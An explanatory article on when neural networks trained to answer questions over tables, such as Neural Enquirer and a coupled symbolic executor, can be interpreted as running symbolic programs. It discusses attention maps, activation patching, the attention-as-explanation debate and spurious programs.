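# When neural networks trained to execute queries can be read as symbolic programs

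## Query execution in a neural network and what counts as a symbolic interpretation

Query execution means computing the answer to a question from given data, such as a table, by steps like filtering rows, finding a maximum and reading a cell. Database software does this by running a program. Since about 2015, researchers have also trained neural networks to take a question in ordinary English and a table as input and output one of the table's cells. In the most basic setup, the training examples contain questions, tables and correct answers, but no programs. A network that learns to answer well from such examples may have formed a kind of program internally. A symbolic interpretation is a mapping from the network's internal states to the steps and values of a program that a person can read.

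*Coupling Distributed and Symbolic Execution for Natural Language Queries* (Mou, Lu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the task with a small table of Olympic Games. The Area column gives the size of the host country, and the figures are invented.

| City | Year | Duration | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2000 | 30 | 200 |
| Athens | 2004 | 20 | 250 |
| Beijing | 2008 | 25 | 350 |
| London | 2012 | 35 | 300 |
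| Rio de Janeiro | 2016 | 40 | 200 |

Their question is "How long is the game with the largest host country size?" A person answering it by hand would find the largest value in the Area column, 350, in Beijing's row, and then read that row's Duration, 25. As a program, this is argmax(Area) followed by select_value(Duration), where argmax picks the row with the highest value in a column. The answer, 25, is the query's denotation on this table.

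Mou and colleagues also give a longer query, which asks for the duration of the latest game whose host country is smaller than the one with a GDP of 250. Answering it takes four steps: find the row with a GDP of 250, keep the rows with a smaller country size, select the one with the latest year, and read its duration.

### Three ways to get to 25

One way to answer a question is to translate it into a command and run that command on a database. In the slides for their talk, Mou and colleagues write the command as "select Duration where area = max(area)". Someone may doubt that the command expresses the question, but we know how the system got the answer, because the database software executed that command.

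A symbolic executor puts the program inside the model. Mou and colleagues gave theirs six operators (select_row, argmin, argmax, greater_than, less_than and select_value) and a signal to stop. At each step a neural network predicts one operator and one column, and ordinary code applies the operator to the table. Between steps the model stores a 1 for every row still selected and a 0 for every other row. For the Beijing question, the five rows start at 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and become 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 after argmax(Area). It may be hard to tell why the network predicted argmax, but it is clear what happened after the prediction.

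A distributed executor has no operators and works on vectors (lists of numbers) from beginning to end. The standard example is the model in *Neural Enquirer* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which was built for tables of this kind. Instead of a 0 or 1 for each row, it computes a vector of 20 numbers, and the design doesn't specify which of them, if any, means "selected". The model gives the highest probability to the cell containing 25. If a program produced that result, somebody has to find it, so the question of interpretation comes up here and not with the database command.

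Such an opaque model is attractive because it is much easier to train. A symbolic executor makes discrete choices, so a slight change to its parameters usually leaves the output unchanged, and the training procedure has no gradient to follow. It has to try programs and see which ones return the right answer. For a four-step query on a table with ten columns, Mou and colleagues estimate that random choices would produce the correct sequence with a probability of about 7.7 × 10⁻⁸, or one in thirteen million.

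### The parts of the machinery

An embedding is a vector that stands for a word, a table cell or a column name. Training adjusts its numbers along with the rest of the network. In the distributed executor, each cell's vector combines the embedding of its value with that of its column name, so 200 under Area gets a different vector from 200 under another column.

To read from a column, the executor uses softmax attention. A small network computes a score for each column from the question, the column's name and a summary of the previous step. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

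pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Suppose Area scores 4 and the other three columns score 1 each. The field attention then gives Area a weight of about 0.87 and the others about 0.04 each. For each row, the executor adds up the cell vectors in proportion to these weights, so the result for the Beijing row comes mostly from the 350, with small contributions from the other cells. All rows share the same weights, which makes the operation resemble reading down a column.

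Another small network combines this blend with the question and the earlier results into a new vector for the row. The model then summarizes the whole table by taking the highest number at each vector position across all rows. Yin and colleagues included this summary so that the model could handle maxima and minima, which require comparing rows. After several such steps, the last layer uses a softmax over all the cells to give each one a probability.

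Every one of these operations is differentiable: a small change in any parameter produces a small change in the output that one can calculate. That permits end-to-end training, in which gradient descent repeatedly nudges all the parameters in the direction that raises log p(correct cell), summed over the training examples. For the Beijing question the only pressure is towards a higher probability for the 25. Step-by-step supervision adds a second term:

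log p(correct cell) + α Σₜ log w(correct column at step t)

Here w is the field attention on the column that the true program reads at step t, and α sets how much this term counts (Yin and colleagues used 0.2). Training now also rewards attention to Area at the right step, but someone has to supply the label "Area".

Most language models are transformers, which lack this table-shaped layout. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a transformer as a stack of layers, often 12 to 96, that process a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer contains several attention heads. From each token's current vector, a head computes a query (unrelated to the question put to a table), a key and a value. The head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key, then dividing by the square root of the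 number of entries in each vector, q·k/√d. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The layer adds the combined output of its heads to the token's vector, passes the result through a small feedforward network and adds that output too. If a transformer receives the Olympic table as text, its heads distribute weight over tokens, and no part of it is designed to select columns.

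Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations, the internal vectors it computes on a particular input, to see what effect they have. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the model's preference moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for the other activations of interest. The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. A patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language, but could miss where it represents the landmark.

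### Claims of different strength

People who say that a network "executes argmax" may mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

In the weakest sense, a symbolic interpretation means that an internal state looks like a program step. Someone inspects the field attention for the Beijing question, sees most of the weight on Area and then on Duration, and recognises the program. Yin and colleagues interpreted their model this way, writing that "we can guess confidently" which operation each step performed. This is a guess because the weights only show which column the model read. Weight on Area is equally consistent with argmax, argmin and greater_than. The few examples picked for display also may not be typical.

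Showing that the states match the true program across many queries also requires knowing the true program. This is one reason so much of the work uses artificial data, where the software that generates the questions records the steps as well. The usual measure is execution accuracy, the share of queries for which every operator and column is right. Counting correct answers is no substitute, because a wrong program can return the right answer. For the question "How long is the latest game?", the true program, argmax(Year) and then select_value(Duration), returns 40. But the latest game in the table is also the longest, so argmax(Duration) and then select_value(Duration) returns 40 too. The second program is called spurious because it finds the length of the longest game, not the latest one.

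Even a perfect match doesn't show that the network uses the matched states. A state might track the word "largest" in the question while the network computes the answer another way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. In the paper's example, if a layer's activations predict when a language model refuses requests, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. By this standard, a resemblance in one example and a match over ten thousand queries are both associations, though the larger sample makes the association far more secure.

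The strongest claim is that changing a state changes the answer as the program predicts. Suppose certain vectors in the distributed executor are thought to hold the row selected by the first step. One can test this by saving those vectors from a run of "Which city hosted the earliest game?", for which the program selects the Sydney row and returns Sydney, and putting them into a run of the Beijing question. If the vectors hold only the selected row, the rest of the computation should read Duration from Sydney's row and return 30, which is not the answer to either question. An answer of "Sydney" would suggest that the patch had carried over the whole first question, and an unchanged 25 would suggest that the vectors had no effect. Such a specific prediction is much less likely to come true by accident than a prediction that the answer will merely change. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues,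 2026) says that such interventions show what a model uses, whereas observation shows only what it represents. An interpretation is called faithful if it describes the computation that actually produces the output, and interventions are the most direct evidence for that.

Patching results are not conclusive evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that restore a behaviour, which show that a state is sufficient for it, from patches that break it, which show that the state is necessary; neither result implies the other. A state late in the network can restore an answer because it already contains the results of everything before it. A state can also play a role even if patching it has no effect: *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports that patching a single head often fails to alter a language model's choice, because other heads counteract the change. Patching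 one place at a time can also miss interactions between states. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), in an idealised case with two places and interactions up to the third degree, this procedure cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions along which the interactions may vary. With five places the figure is 71.4%. Joshi and colleagues stress that a patch that succeeds on the tested inputs does not establish that the mechanism is the only one, or that it will operate on new inputs.

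### Readability by design and by training

The symbolic executor is readable because its builders designed it to be. *Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches* (Liu, Lu and Mou, 2023) sets three conditions for this: the model must express its intermediate steps as discrete variables, those variables must matter to the task, and no connection may bypass them from input to output. If such a connection existed, the network could use it to produce answers and leave the readable variables unused. These conditions guarantee readable steps but not correct ones, since a symbolic executor can still run the spurious program for the latest game.

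In emergent readability, the more surprising kind, the design lets a state take any form, and training on answers gives it one that a person can recognise. For example, filter heads in language models are attention heads that carry the condition for picking items from a list, although nobody designed them to do so.

Field attention is an intermediate case. Mou and colleagues call it "naturally interpretable" in their slides, and in one sense it almost has to be, because the architecture provides one weight per named column at every step. Any setting of those weights can be read as a choice of columns, even a senseless one. Training still has to make the network choose the right column at the right step. The row vectors have no such labels, so finding a readable row selection would be more impressive.

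Mou and colleagues noticed that a distributed executor's field attention generally, but imperfectly, matched column selection, and they used its output to help start the training of a symbolic executor. In their paper's closing section, they listed the open question "When do neural networks exhibit symbolic interpretations?" They proposed no answer, but their results suggest that it may depend on three things.

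Whether a neural executor can be read symbolically depends partly on the task. On a four-step query, the executor trained only on answers attended to the wrong column in the first step and the right columns in the other three. The training signal also matters, since attention became nearly perfect once the researchers used the symbolic executor's steps as supervision. Architecture seems to matter too, though not always as intended. When they gave the distributed executor an explicit gate for each row to encourage a readable row selection, the gates meant little and performance fell. These influences are hard to separate. Yin and colleagues suspected that the signal from the answer fades as it passes back through the layers to the earliest steps. If so, a longer query both makes the task harder and weakens the training signal.

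## Reading the attention of a trained table executor

Yin and colleagues' distributed model, Neural Enquirer, has a query encoder, a table encoder and five stacked layers called executors. After training it, they examined its field attention to work out how it had learned to answer queries.

### From question to answer in five executors

The query encoder is a recurrent network that goes through the question word by word in both directions and joins its two final states into one vector, q. For the cell in row m and column n, the table encoder combines the embedding of the value, vₘₙ, with that of the column name, fₙ:

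eₘₙ = tanh(W[vₘₙ; fₙ] + b)

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and training sets W and b.

In each of the first four executors, a reader computes the field attention and the blend for each row, an annotator computes the new row vectors, and max-pooling condenses these into one table vector. With a prime marking the vectors from the previous executor, the formulas are:

wₙ = exp F(fₙ, q, g′) / Σₖ exp F(fₖ, q, g′)

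rₘ = Σₙ wₙ eₘₙ

aₘ = G(rₘ, q, a′ₘ, g′)

g[k] = maxₘ aₘ[k]

Here w is the field attention, r the blend, a the row vector and g the table vector. F and G are small neural networks with separate parameters in each executor. F doesn't receive the cell values, so the contents of the table can influence the weights only through g′. Executor 1 has no earlier results to use, so its weights depend only on the question and the column names.

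Executor 5 has no reader. A third network, H, scores every cell directly, and a softmax over the whole table turns the scores into probabilities:

p(m, n) = exp H(eₘₙ, q, a′ₘ, g′) / Σ exp H over all cells

Yin and colleagues illustrate the design with the question "Which city hosted the longest Olympic Games before the Games in Beijing?" In their small table, Sydney (2000) has a duration of 20, Athens (2004) 35, Beijing (2008) 30 and London (2012) 40. The answer is Athens, because London's longer Games came after Beijing's. The five executors could find it like this:

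| Executor | Column it reads | What the row vectors would hold | What the table vector would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City | A mark on Beijing's row | Nothing needed yet |
| 2 | Year | 2008, in Beijing's row only | 2008 |
| 3 | Year | A mark on the rows before 2008 | Nothing new |
| 4 | Duration | 20 for Sydney and 35 for Athens | 35 |
| 5 | All cells | No new row vectors | The cell "Athens" gets the highest probability |

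The formulas allow this plan but don't require it. They also explain why finding the row with the maximum takes two executors. Executor 4 computes each row vector before it has compared the durations, and only the pooling afterwards produces the 35. Executor 5 then has to find the row that the 35 came from and the right column in that row.

### What the model learned from answers alone

Yin and colleagues described their experiments as a proof of concept on small tables. Their software filled tables of ten rows and ten columns with invented facts about Olympic Games, using 120 place names and 120 numbers, and generated the questions from templates. Numbers, like other words, start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn from examples that 2008 comes after 2004.

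There are four types of query. A lookup might ask how many people took part in the game in Beijing, and a superlative might ask when the latest game took place. A filter-then-maximum query might ask for the duration of the game with the most medals among those with fewer than 3,000 participants. A nested query needs the result of another query first, as in "Which country hosted the longest game before the game in Athens?" The two training sets had 25,000 and 100,000 examples, and nested queries made up two fifths of each. The test set had 5,000 questions of each type and shared no tables or questions with the training sets.

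The table gives the share of correct answers. The last two columns are for models that also received step-by-step supervision.

| Query type | Answers only, 25,000 | Answers only, 100,000 | With step labels, 25,000 | With step labels, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 96.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Superlative | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Filter, then maximum | 80.4% | 98.5% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
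| Nested | 60.5% | 64.7% | 92.1% | 99.7% |
| Overall | 84.0% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

Sempre, a program that translates questions into formal queries, scored 65.2% overall and 34.4% on nested queries after training on the smaller set. Neural Enquirer did much better. Quadrupling its training data brought it close to solving the filter-then-maximum queries but barely helped with nested ones.

Even 64.7% may overstate how well the model handled nested queries. A model that ignored the part about Athens and returned the country with the longest game of all would be right whenever that game preceded the one in Athens. If the reference game is a random row, the columns are independent and have no ties, and at least one game precedes the reference game, this happens exactly half the time. A model that also favoured early years could do somewhat better than half without ever locating Athens. The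 accuracy on nested queries therefore doesn't show whether the model usually ran the inner query.

### What the attention maps showed

The attention maps come mostly from the model trained on 100,000 examples without step labels. For the query about medals and participants, which the model answered correctly, Executor 3 attended to the participants column and Executor 4 to the medals column. Executor 5 then gave a high probability to a cell in the duration column. This order matches the true program, which has a filter, then a maximum, then a readout. The weights of Executors 1 and 2 seemed meaningless. Yin and colleagues attributed this to the query needing only three steps, and suggested that the model had learned to perform them in the last three executors.

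The model also answered the nested query about Athens correctly, and its last three executors again corresponded to the filter, maximum and readout steps. The first two should have found Athens in the city column and then its year, but their attention weights were scattered over several columns. The first two executors were also hard to interpret on another nested query, which the model got wrong. That query asked for the audience of the earliest game that lasted longer than the one in 1956.

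In a third case, the model departs from the expected program for a sensible reason. In one variant of the experiment, the researchers left the embeddings of all place names at their random starting values, so the model could use them only to match a name in the question with the same name in the table. They then tested it on names absent from training. With the larger training set, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 89.8%. When asked "How many people watched the game in Macau?", the model attended first to the city column, in Executor 3, and then to the country column, in Executor 4. A random vector does not indicate whether Macau is a city or a country, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned to scan every column where the name might belong. Scoring the model against the true program, which uses only the city column, would count the extra step as a mistake. Yin and colleagues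 did not report whether the model also checks the country column for cities that appeared in training.

They also extended the model to pairs of tables, where some questions require joining the two through a shared country column. The model answered 81.5% of these join questions correctly, compared with 99.7% of the questions that needed only one table. In the example they showed, the first executor on one table spread its attention over country and year. They interpreted this as the model carrying both values forward, using the country to find the matching row in the other table and the year to answer the question.

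### How far inspection goes

These readings are plausible, and the match on the medals query would be quite a coincidence if the attention were arbitrary. But there are several reasons to be careful with them.

Executor 5's map is weaker evidence than it seems. Executor 5 has no reader, so its map shows the probabilities of the answers, and for any correctly answered query the most likely cell is in the right column by definition. The evidence from the medals query therefore rests on the attention maps of Executors 3 and 4. For both this query and the nested query about Athens, the maps follow the order of the program, which is the reverse of the order in which the question mentions the columns. A model that worked through the phrases of a question from last to first would produce similar maps.

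An executor's attention weights must sum to one, so it appears to select columns even when it is idle. Anyone interpreting the maps must therefore decide which executors to disregard. Yin and colleagues disregarded the first two on the medals query because those executors were not needed, and on the Athens query because they had not been trained properly. In the two-table example, the researchers treated divided attention as meaningful. Each explanation is reasonable, but with all of them available, few maps would have counted against a symbolic interpretation.

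We can only guess at the operators, because the comparing and filtering happen inside G. A program that selects a row by one column and reads another works for any pair of columns, but a further experiment suggests that the model learned something less general. It was trained on tables with only five of the ten columns at a time, then tested on full tables with questions that combined columns in new ways. It scored 77.7% overall and only 68.2% on lookups, the simplest type of question. The model may have failed at choosing the columns or at operating on them, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two.

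Yin and colleagues showed attention maps for only five questions. Their software recorded the correct column for every step because they needed it for the step labels, so they could have counted how often the attention matched it over the whole test set. Mou and colleagues later used this attention as labels to train a symbolic executor, which depends on the attention being right more often than a few examples can show.

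### The effect of step-by-step supervision

Step-by-step supervision adds 0.2 × ln w to the training objective at each step, where w is the executor's weight on the labelled column. In Yin and colleagues' 2016 workshop version, only Executors 1 to 4 have field attention, so the term applies only to them. The term is zero when an executor puts all its weight on the labelled column, and falls to 0.2 × ln 0.1, or about −0.46, when it spreads its weight evenly over ten columns.

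The labels raised overall accuracy to 96.4% with the smaller training set and 99.9% with the larger. On the nested query about Athens, every executor with field attention now placed a weight of 1.0 on the right column. Executors 3 and 4 attended to the same columns as before, but the attention of the first two changed a great deal. The researchers suggested that the model had learned a different way of executing the query.

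The clean attention maps are weak evidence for a symbolic interpretation, because the training procedure rewarded those weights. The rise in accuracy on nested queries, from 64.7% to 99.7%, is more informative. It shows that the same architecture could always represent a good solution, but training on answers had failed to find one. More data was a poor substitute for labels, since 25,000 labelled examples beat 100,000 unlabelled ones by 27 percentage points on nested queries.

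Yin and colleagues attributed the obscure early steps to vanishing gradients, in which the training signal from the answer fades as it travels back to Executors 1 and 2. The success of the column labels is consistent with this explanation, because they give each executor its own training signal. But the labels also specify which column to read at each step, which the answers do not, and that information alone might have kept the model from learning a shortcut such as ignoring the inner query. The researchers did not test their explanation separately, for example by measuring the gradients in the early executors or by giving those executors a direct training signal without column labels.

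### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers began to dispute openly whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined text models in which a recurrent network produces one vector per word and attention combines these vectors for a final prediction. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

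For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention and compared this ranking with one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each word and another based on how much the output changed when they removed the word. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For film reviews, the correlation with gradients was about 0.37. On three sets of simple questions about short stories, which require one, two or three supporting facts, it was 0.23, 0.17 and 0.30. In models that processed each word separately before applying attention, it was 0.66, 0.84 and 0.76. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network in the other models caused the low correlations, because its vector for one word may contain information from all the others.

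In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave almost the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They could often find such substitute weights for other texts. The exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth either, and that the attention module might be unlikely to produce their substitute weights.

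Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) focused on that last point in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the substitute weights came from a separate search for each text and so did not belong to any trained model. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, and they proposed four tests of their own.

The simplest test fixed the attention at equal weights and retrained the model. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention there and altering it could prove little. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test trained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between training runs. The third test gave the original model's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes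 task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original model's weights, so the original weights contained useful information about the words.

For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. It succeeded, though the attention weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. The second model's weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network, which scored 0.503 with them on diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to people, but that the second models should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation cautious.

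Neural Enquirer's attention is easier to interpret than that of the recurrent text models in one respect. Its table encoder computes each cell's vector from only that cell's value and column name, much like the simpler models in which attention agreed well with gradients. If Executor 3 puts all its weight on the participants column, it gets no information from the other nine columns at that step. When the attention map is sharp, the executor can therefore have used little beyond the highly weighted columns, the question and earlier results. When the map is scattered, G might still recover the value it needs from the blend. The maps of Executors 3 and 4 are therefore more trustworthy than those of the first two, at least for columns. Yin and colleagues did not report testing equal weights or comparing random starting points, so it is unknown whether the filter would end up in Executor 3 each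 time.

Later work has moved away from a general yes or no. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to rank input words by importance, since saliency methods exist for that purpose. The objection has less force for a table executor, because the aim is to find out which column the model reads at which step, and an overall ranking of the inputs doesn't show that. According to Kadem and Zheng's review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then need to confirm by intervening on the model.

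Such interventions have given mixed results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) removed random parts of the input to language models, measured the effect on the output, and learned a coefficient for each attention head that reflects how well its weights predict these effects. With these coefficients applied, attention weights identified influential text about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every new example, even for a model where a plain average over heads did badly. Attention can therefore be a good guide to what a model uses, once experiments have shown which heads are reliable.

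Other results are less encouraging. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested attention in a detector of fake speech. The weights correlated with the measured effect of what they pointed to in one test condition (0.62) but not in the other (−0.28, statistically indistinguishable from zero), although the attention maps were equally stable in both. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. Performance did not improve overall, and in two of the four models it did not change at all. However, they had confirmed the increase only over short distances, not over the longer ones where they looked for an effect.

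Some researchers now study why an attention head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features, which are meaningful components of a model's internal vectors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into interpretable parts. For Neural Enquirer, a similar analysis would explain how F computes a high score for the participants column.

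Identifying which operation a head performs is harder still. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads that a language model needed for arithmetic on clock times and whose activations contained readable information about the task. Copying the activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more likely, but copying them from another subtraction prompt increased its likelihood even more. The heads evidently carried some information about the prompt, but the experiment gave no reason to identify it as addition.

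## Comparing a model's steps with the true program

Researchers who know the true program for every test question can count how often a model follows it, whereas a few attention maps can only suggest a program. Mou and colleagues did this count for a symbolic executor on the synthetic Olympic tables built for Neural Enquirer, where the software that generated the questions also recorded the steps. They trained the executor on 25,000 questions using only the answers and, as a small concession, the number of steps. They used the recorded programs themselves only for testing.

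### How the coupled executor learns

At each step the symbolic executor chooses an operator and a column. The operators work as follows:

| Operator | Effect on the chosen column |
|---|---|
| select_row | Selects the row whose value the question mentions |
| argmin, argmax | Keeps the row with the lowest or highest value among those selected so far |
| less_than, greater_than | Selects the rows with a lower or higher value than the row selected before |
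| select_value | Reads the answer from the selected row |
| Stop signal | Ends the program |

For the question "Which city hosted the longest game after the game in Athens?" and the table of five games from Sydney to Rio de Janeiro, the program is select_row(City), greater_than(Year), argmax(Duration), select_value(City). It selects the Athens row, then the rows for the later games in Beijing, London and Rio, then the Rio row, which has the longest duration at 40, and returns "Rio de Janeiro".

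Two small recurrent networks choose the operators and the columns. Both start from a vector representing the question and receive no further input, so the program they choose never depends on the contents of the table.

Training has three stages. The researchers first train a distributed executor on the answers. They then record which column the distributed executor attends to most at each step of each training question, and train the symbolic executor's column network on these labels for 40 epochs (passes through the data). The column network then gets up to 70% of the columns right, compared with 10% for guessing. The operator network is not pretrained this way, because the distributed executor has no operators to copy.

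The third stage is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples programs and makes the successful ones more likely. The model samples ten programs for each question. A program gets a reward of 1 if it returns the right answer and 0 if not, regardless of its steps. The researchers then subtract the average reward of the ten and set negative results to zero. If two programs succeed, each counts for 0.8 and the eight failures have no effect. If all ten fail, the model learns nothing from the question. The model makes a tenth of its choices completely at random so that it continues to try options to which it assigns low probability.

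### The odds of finding a program by chance

With six operators and ten columns, there are 60 possible choices at each step. The chance that a random policy picks the right four-step program is

1/(6⁴ × 10⁴) = 1/12,960,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁸

The training set has about 10,000 nested questions, so the model samples about 100,000 programs for them in each epoch. At these odds, it would need about 130 epochs to sample one correct program.

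Mou and colleagues estimate the chance of getting the right answer at random as 1%, since the table has 100 cells. On these estimates, a random policy is about 130,000 times as likely to find the right answer to a four-step question as it is to find the right program. Almost all the early rewards on such questions therefore go to wrong programs.

The borrowed columns change the odds a great deal. If all four columns are right, the model only has to find the operators, and its chance of doing so is 1 in 1,296. If each column is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right 24% of the time and the overall chance is about 1 in 5,400. The model would then find around 19 correct programs for nested questions per epoch. This estimate is rough because the distributed executor's mistakes are not independent and tend to fall on the early steps.

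### Right answers from wrong programs

The table compares a symbolic executor trained by REINFORCE alone with the coupled one. The "answers" columns give the share of correct answers (denotation accuracy), and the "programs" columns give execution accuracy.

| Query type | Alone: answers | Alone: programs | Coupled: answers | Coupled: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
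| Superlative | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Filter, then maximum | 51.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Nested | 52.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Overall | 75.8% | 49.5% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

These results come from the best of three runs, selected on separate validation data. Of the three runs without borrowed columns, one still had an execution accuracy near zero after 2,000 epochs. The other two took 200 epochs to start improving and then stalled at about 50%. With borrowed columns, accuracy rose sharply after a few epochs of REINFORCE.

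On nested queries, the lone executor got more than half the answers right without a single correct program. Mou and colleagues explain that it had learned only the last one or two steps, and that the final result has about an even chance of satisfying the condition it ignored. One such program is the shortcut that may also have helped Neural Enquirer, picking the longest game of all. In a ten-row table, the condition leaves between one and nine games. If it leaves k games, the longest game of all is among them with a probability of k/10. If every k is equally likely, the average is

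(1 + 2 + … + 9)/(9 × 10) = 45/90 = 1/2

In the five-game table, Rio's game is the longest. It is also the longest after Athens, so the shortcut answers that question correctly. For the longest game before London, the shortcut still returns Rio, but the correct answer is Sydney.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the lone executor mastered superlatives but got stuck on nested queries. For "How long is the latest game?", picking the row by a wrong column selects the right game in only about one in ten tables. The true program is right every time, so it soon earns far more reward. On a nested query, the shortcut already earns half the maximum reward, and improving on it takes two correct steps at once, which random choices produce only once in 3,600 tries. If the executor learns to select Athens first but not to apply greater_than next, argmax has only one row to choose from and the answer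 is "Athens", which is worse than the shortcut.

The coupled executor also shows a gap on filter-then-maximum queries, where 99.9% of its answers are correct but only 91.0% of its programs match the recorded ones. If the other 9% gave the right answer by luck half the time, about 95.5% of its answers would be correct. The mismatched programs nearly always give the right answer, so many may be legitimate alternatives to the recorded ones. Mou and colleagues do not discuss these cases. Execution accuracy is stricter than denotation accuracy, but it can count a good program as wrong.

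### What the comparison reveals about the distributed executor

The distributed executor has only dashes in the results table for execution score, because it has no operators to compare with the true ones. Its column choices could have been scored separately, and the 70% from the second stage comes closest to such a measurement. But that figure is for the symbolic executor after it has learned from the attention, is a best case ("up to"), and isn't broken down by step or query type. So there is some quantitative support for the observation that field attention "generally aligns" with column selection, but none for the claim that the distributed executor performs the right operations.

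Once the symbolic executor performed well, Mou and colleagues used the columns it chose as step labels for training the distributed executor. The distributed executor's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 96.5%, about the same as the 96.4% it reached with true labels. The labels also corrected its attention in the early steps of their four-step example.

This result narrows down why attention was so messy in the early steps. The symbolic executor derived the labels from the same 25,000 answers without being given the steps, whereas true labels might have added information missing from the answers. The answers must therefore contain enough information to find the right columns, at least for a learner with six suitable operators.

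The researchers tried to make row selection readable with one-bit gates, but the gates showed little structure and lowered performance. This was a pilot experiment, mentioned in a footnote without figures, so it is weak evidence. Their explanation, that a vector carries more information than one bit, is still plausible. In the Athens question, the second step has to compare every game's year with 2004. The symbolic executor's greater_than operator looks up that year in the selected row. In the distributed executor, 2004 can reach the other rows only through the summary of the row vectors, and a summary of one-bit gates has no room for a year. The vectors may be hard to read partly because they have to carry values like this as well as select rows.

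### Telling programs apart by changing the table

The shortcut on nested queries is a spurious program, like the one that answers "How long is the latest game?" with the length of the longest game. On the five-game table, that program and the true one both return 40. More training on this table can't separate them, but a different table can. Here the values in each column are the same as before, in a new order, except that the years remain sorted:

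| City | Year | Duration | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 2000 | 25 | 300 |
| London | 2004 | 40 | 200 |
| Sydney | 2008 | 20 | 350 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 2012 | 35 | 250 |
| Beijing | 2016 | 30 | 200 |

The true program now returns 30 and the spurious one still returns 40. A random reshuffle of the durations has a one in five chance of putting the 40 next to the latest year and so failing to separate the programs. The chance that five reshuffles all fail is 1 in 3,125.

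Spurious programs are an old problem in semantic parsing, the task of translating questions into programs (often called logical forms). Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied the problem on questions about Wikipedia tables. One question about an athlete's results is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The answer is Thailand, where the athlete finished first in 2007. A program that finds the race with the longest time also returns Thailand. So does one that takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts 1 and looks up the venue for that year. Their search found an average of about 25,000 programs per question that returned the right answer.

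To filter out spurious programs, Pasupat and Liang made "fictitious worlds", tables much like the reordered one above. They drew new cells for each column from its existing values, kept sorted columns sorted, and made sure the table still contained anything the question mentioned. They ran every program on 30 such tables and grouped the programs whose answers matched on every table, which produced an average of 1,237 groups per question.

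People then answered the question on five of the 30 tables. The researchers chose the five that would leave the least uncertainty about which group was right:

(1/N) Σ n log n

where N is the number of groups of programs, and n is the number of groups that share the same answers on the five tables. The sum runs over every set of answers that occurs. With eight groups and base-2 logarithms, tables on which all eight agree leave 3 bits of uncertainty. A split into two sets of four leaves 2 bits, and eight different sets of answers leave none.

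With perfect answers on the five tables, the method eliminated 98.3% of the spurious programs. With answers from crowd workers, it eliminated 92.1%, but it also threw out the correct group in 9% of the examples and every program in 11.3%. Allowing one disagreement reduced the share of examples that lost every program to 3%, but the method then eliminated only 78% of the spurious programs. Each question had thousands of programs, so even a small remaining share can be a lot of programs.

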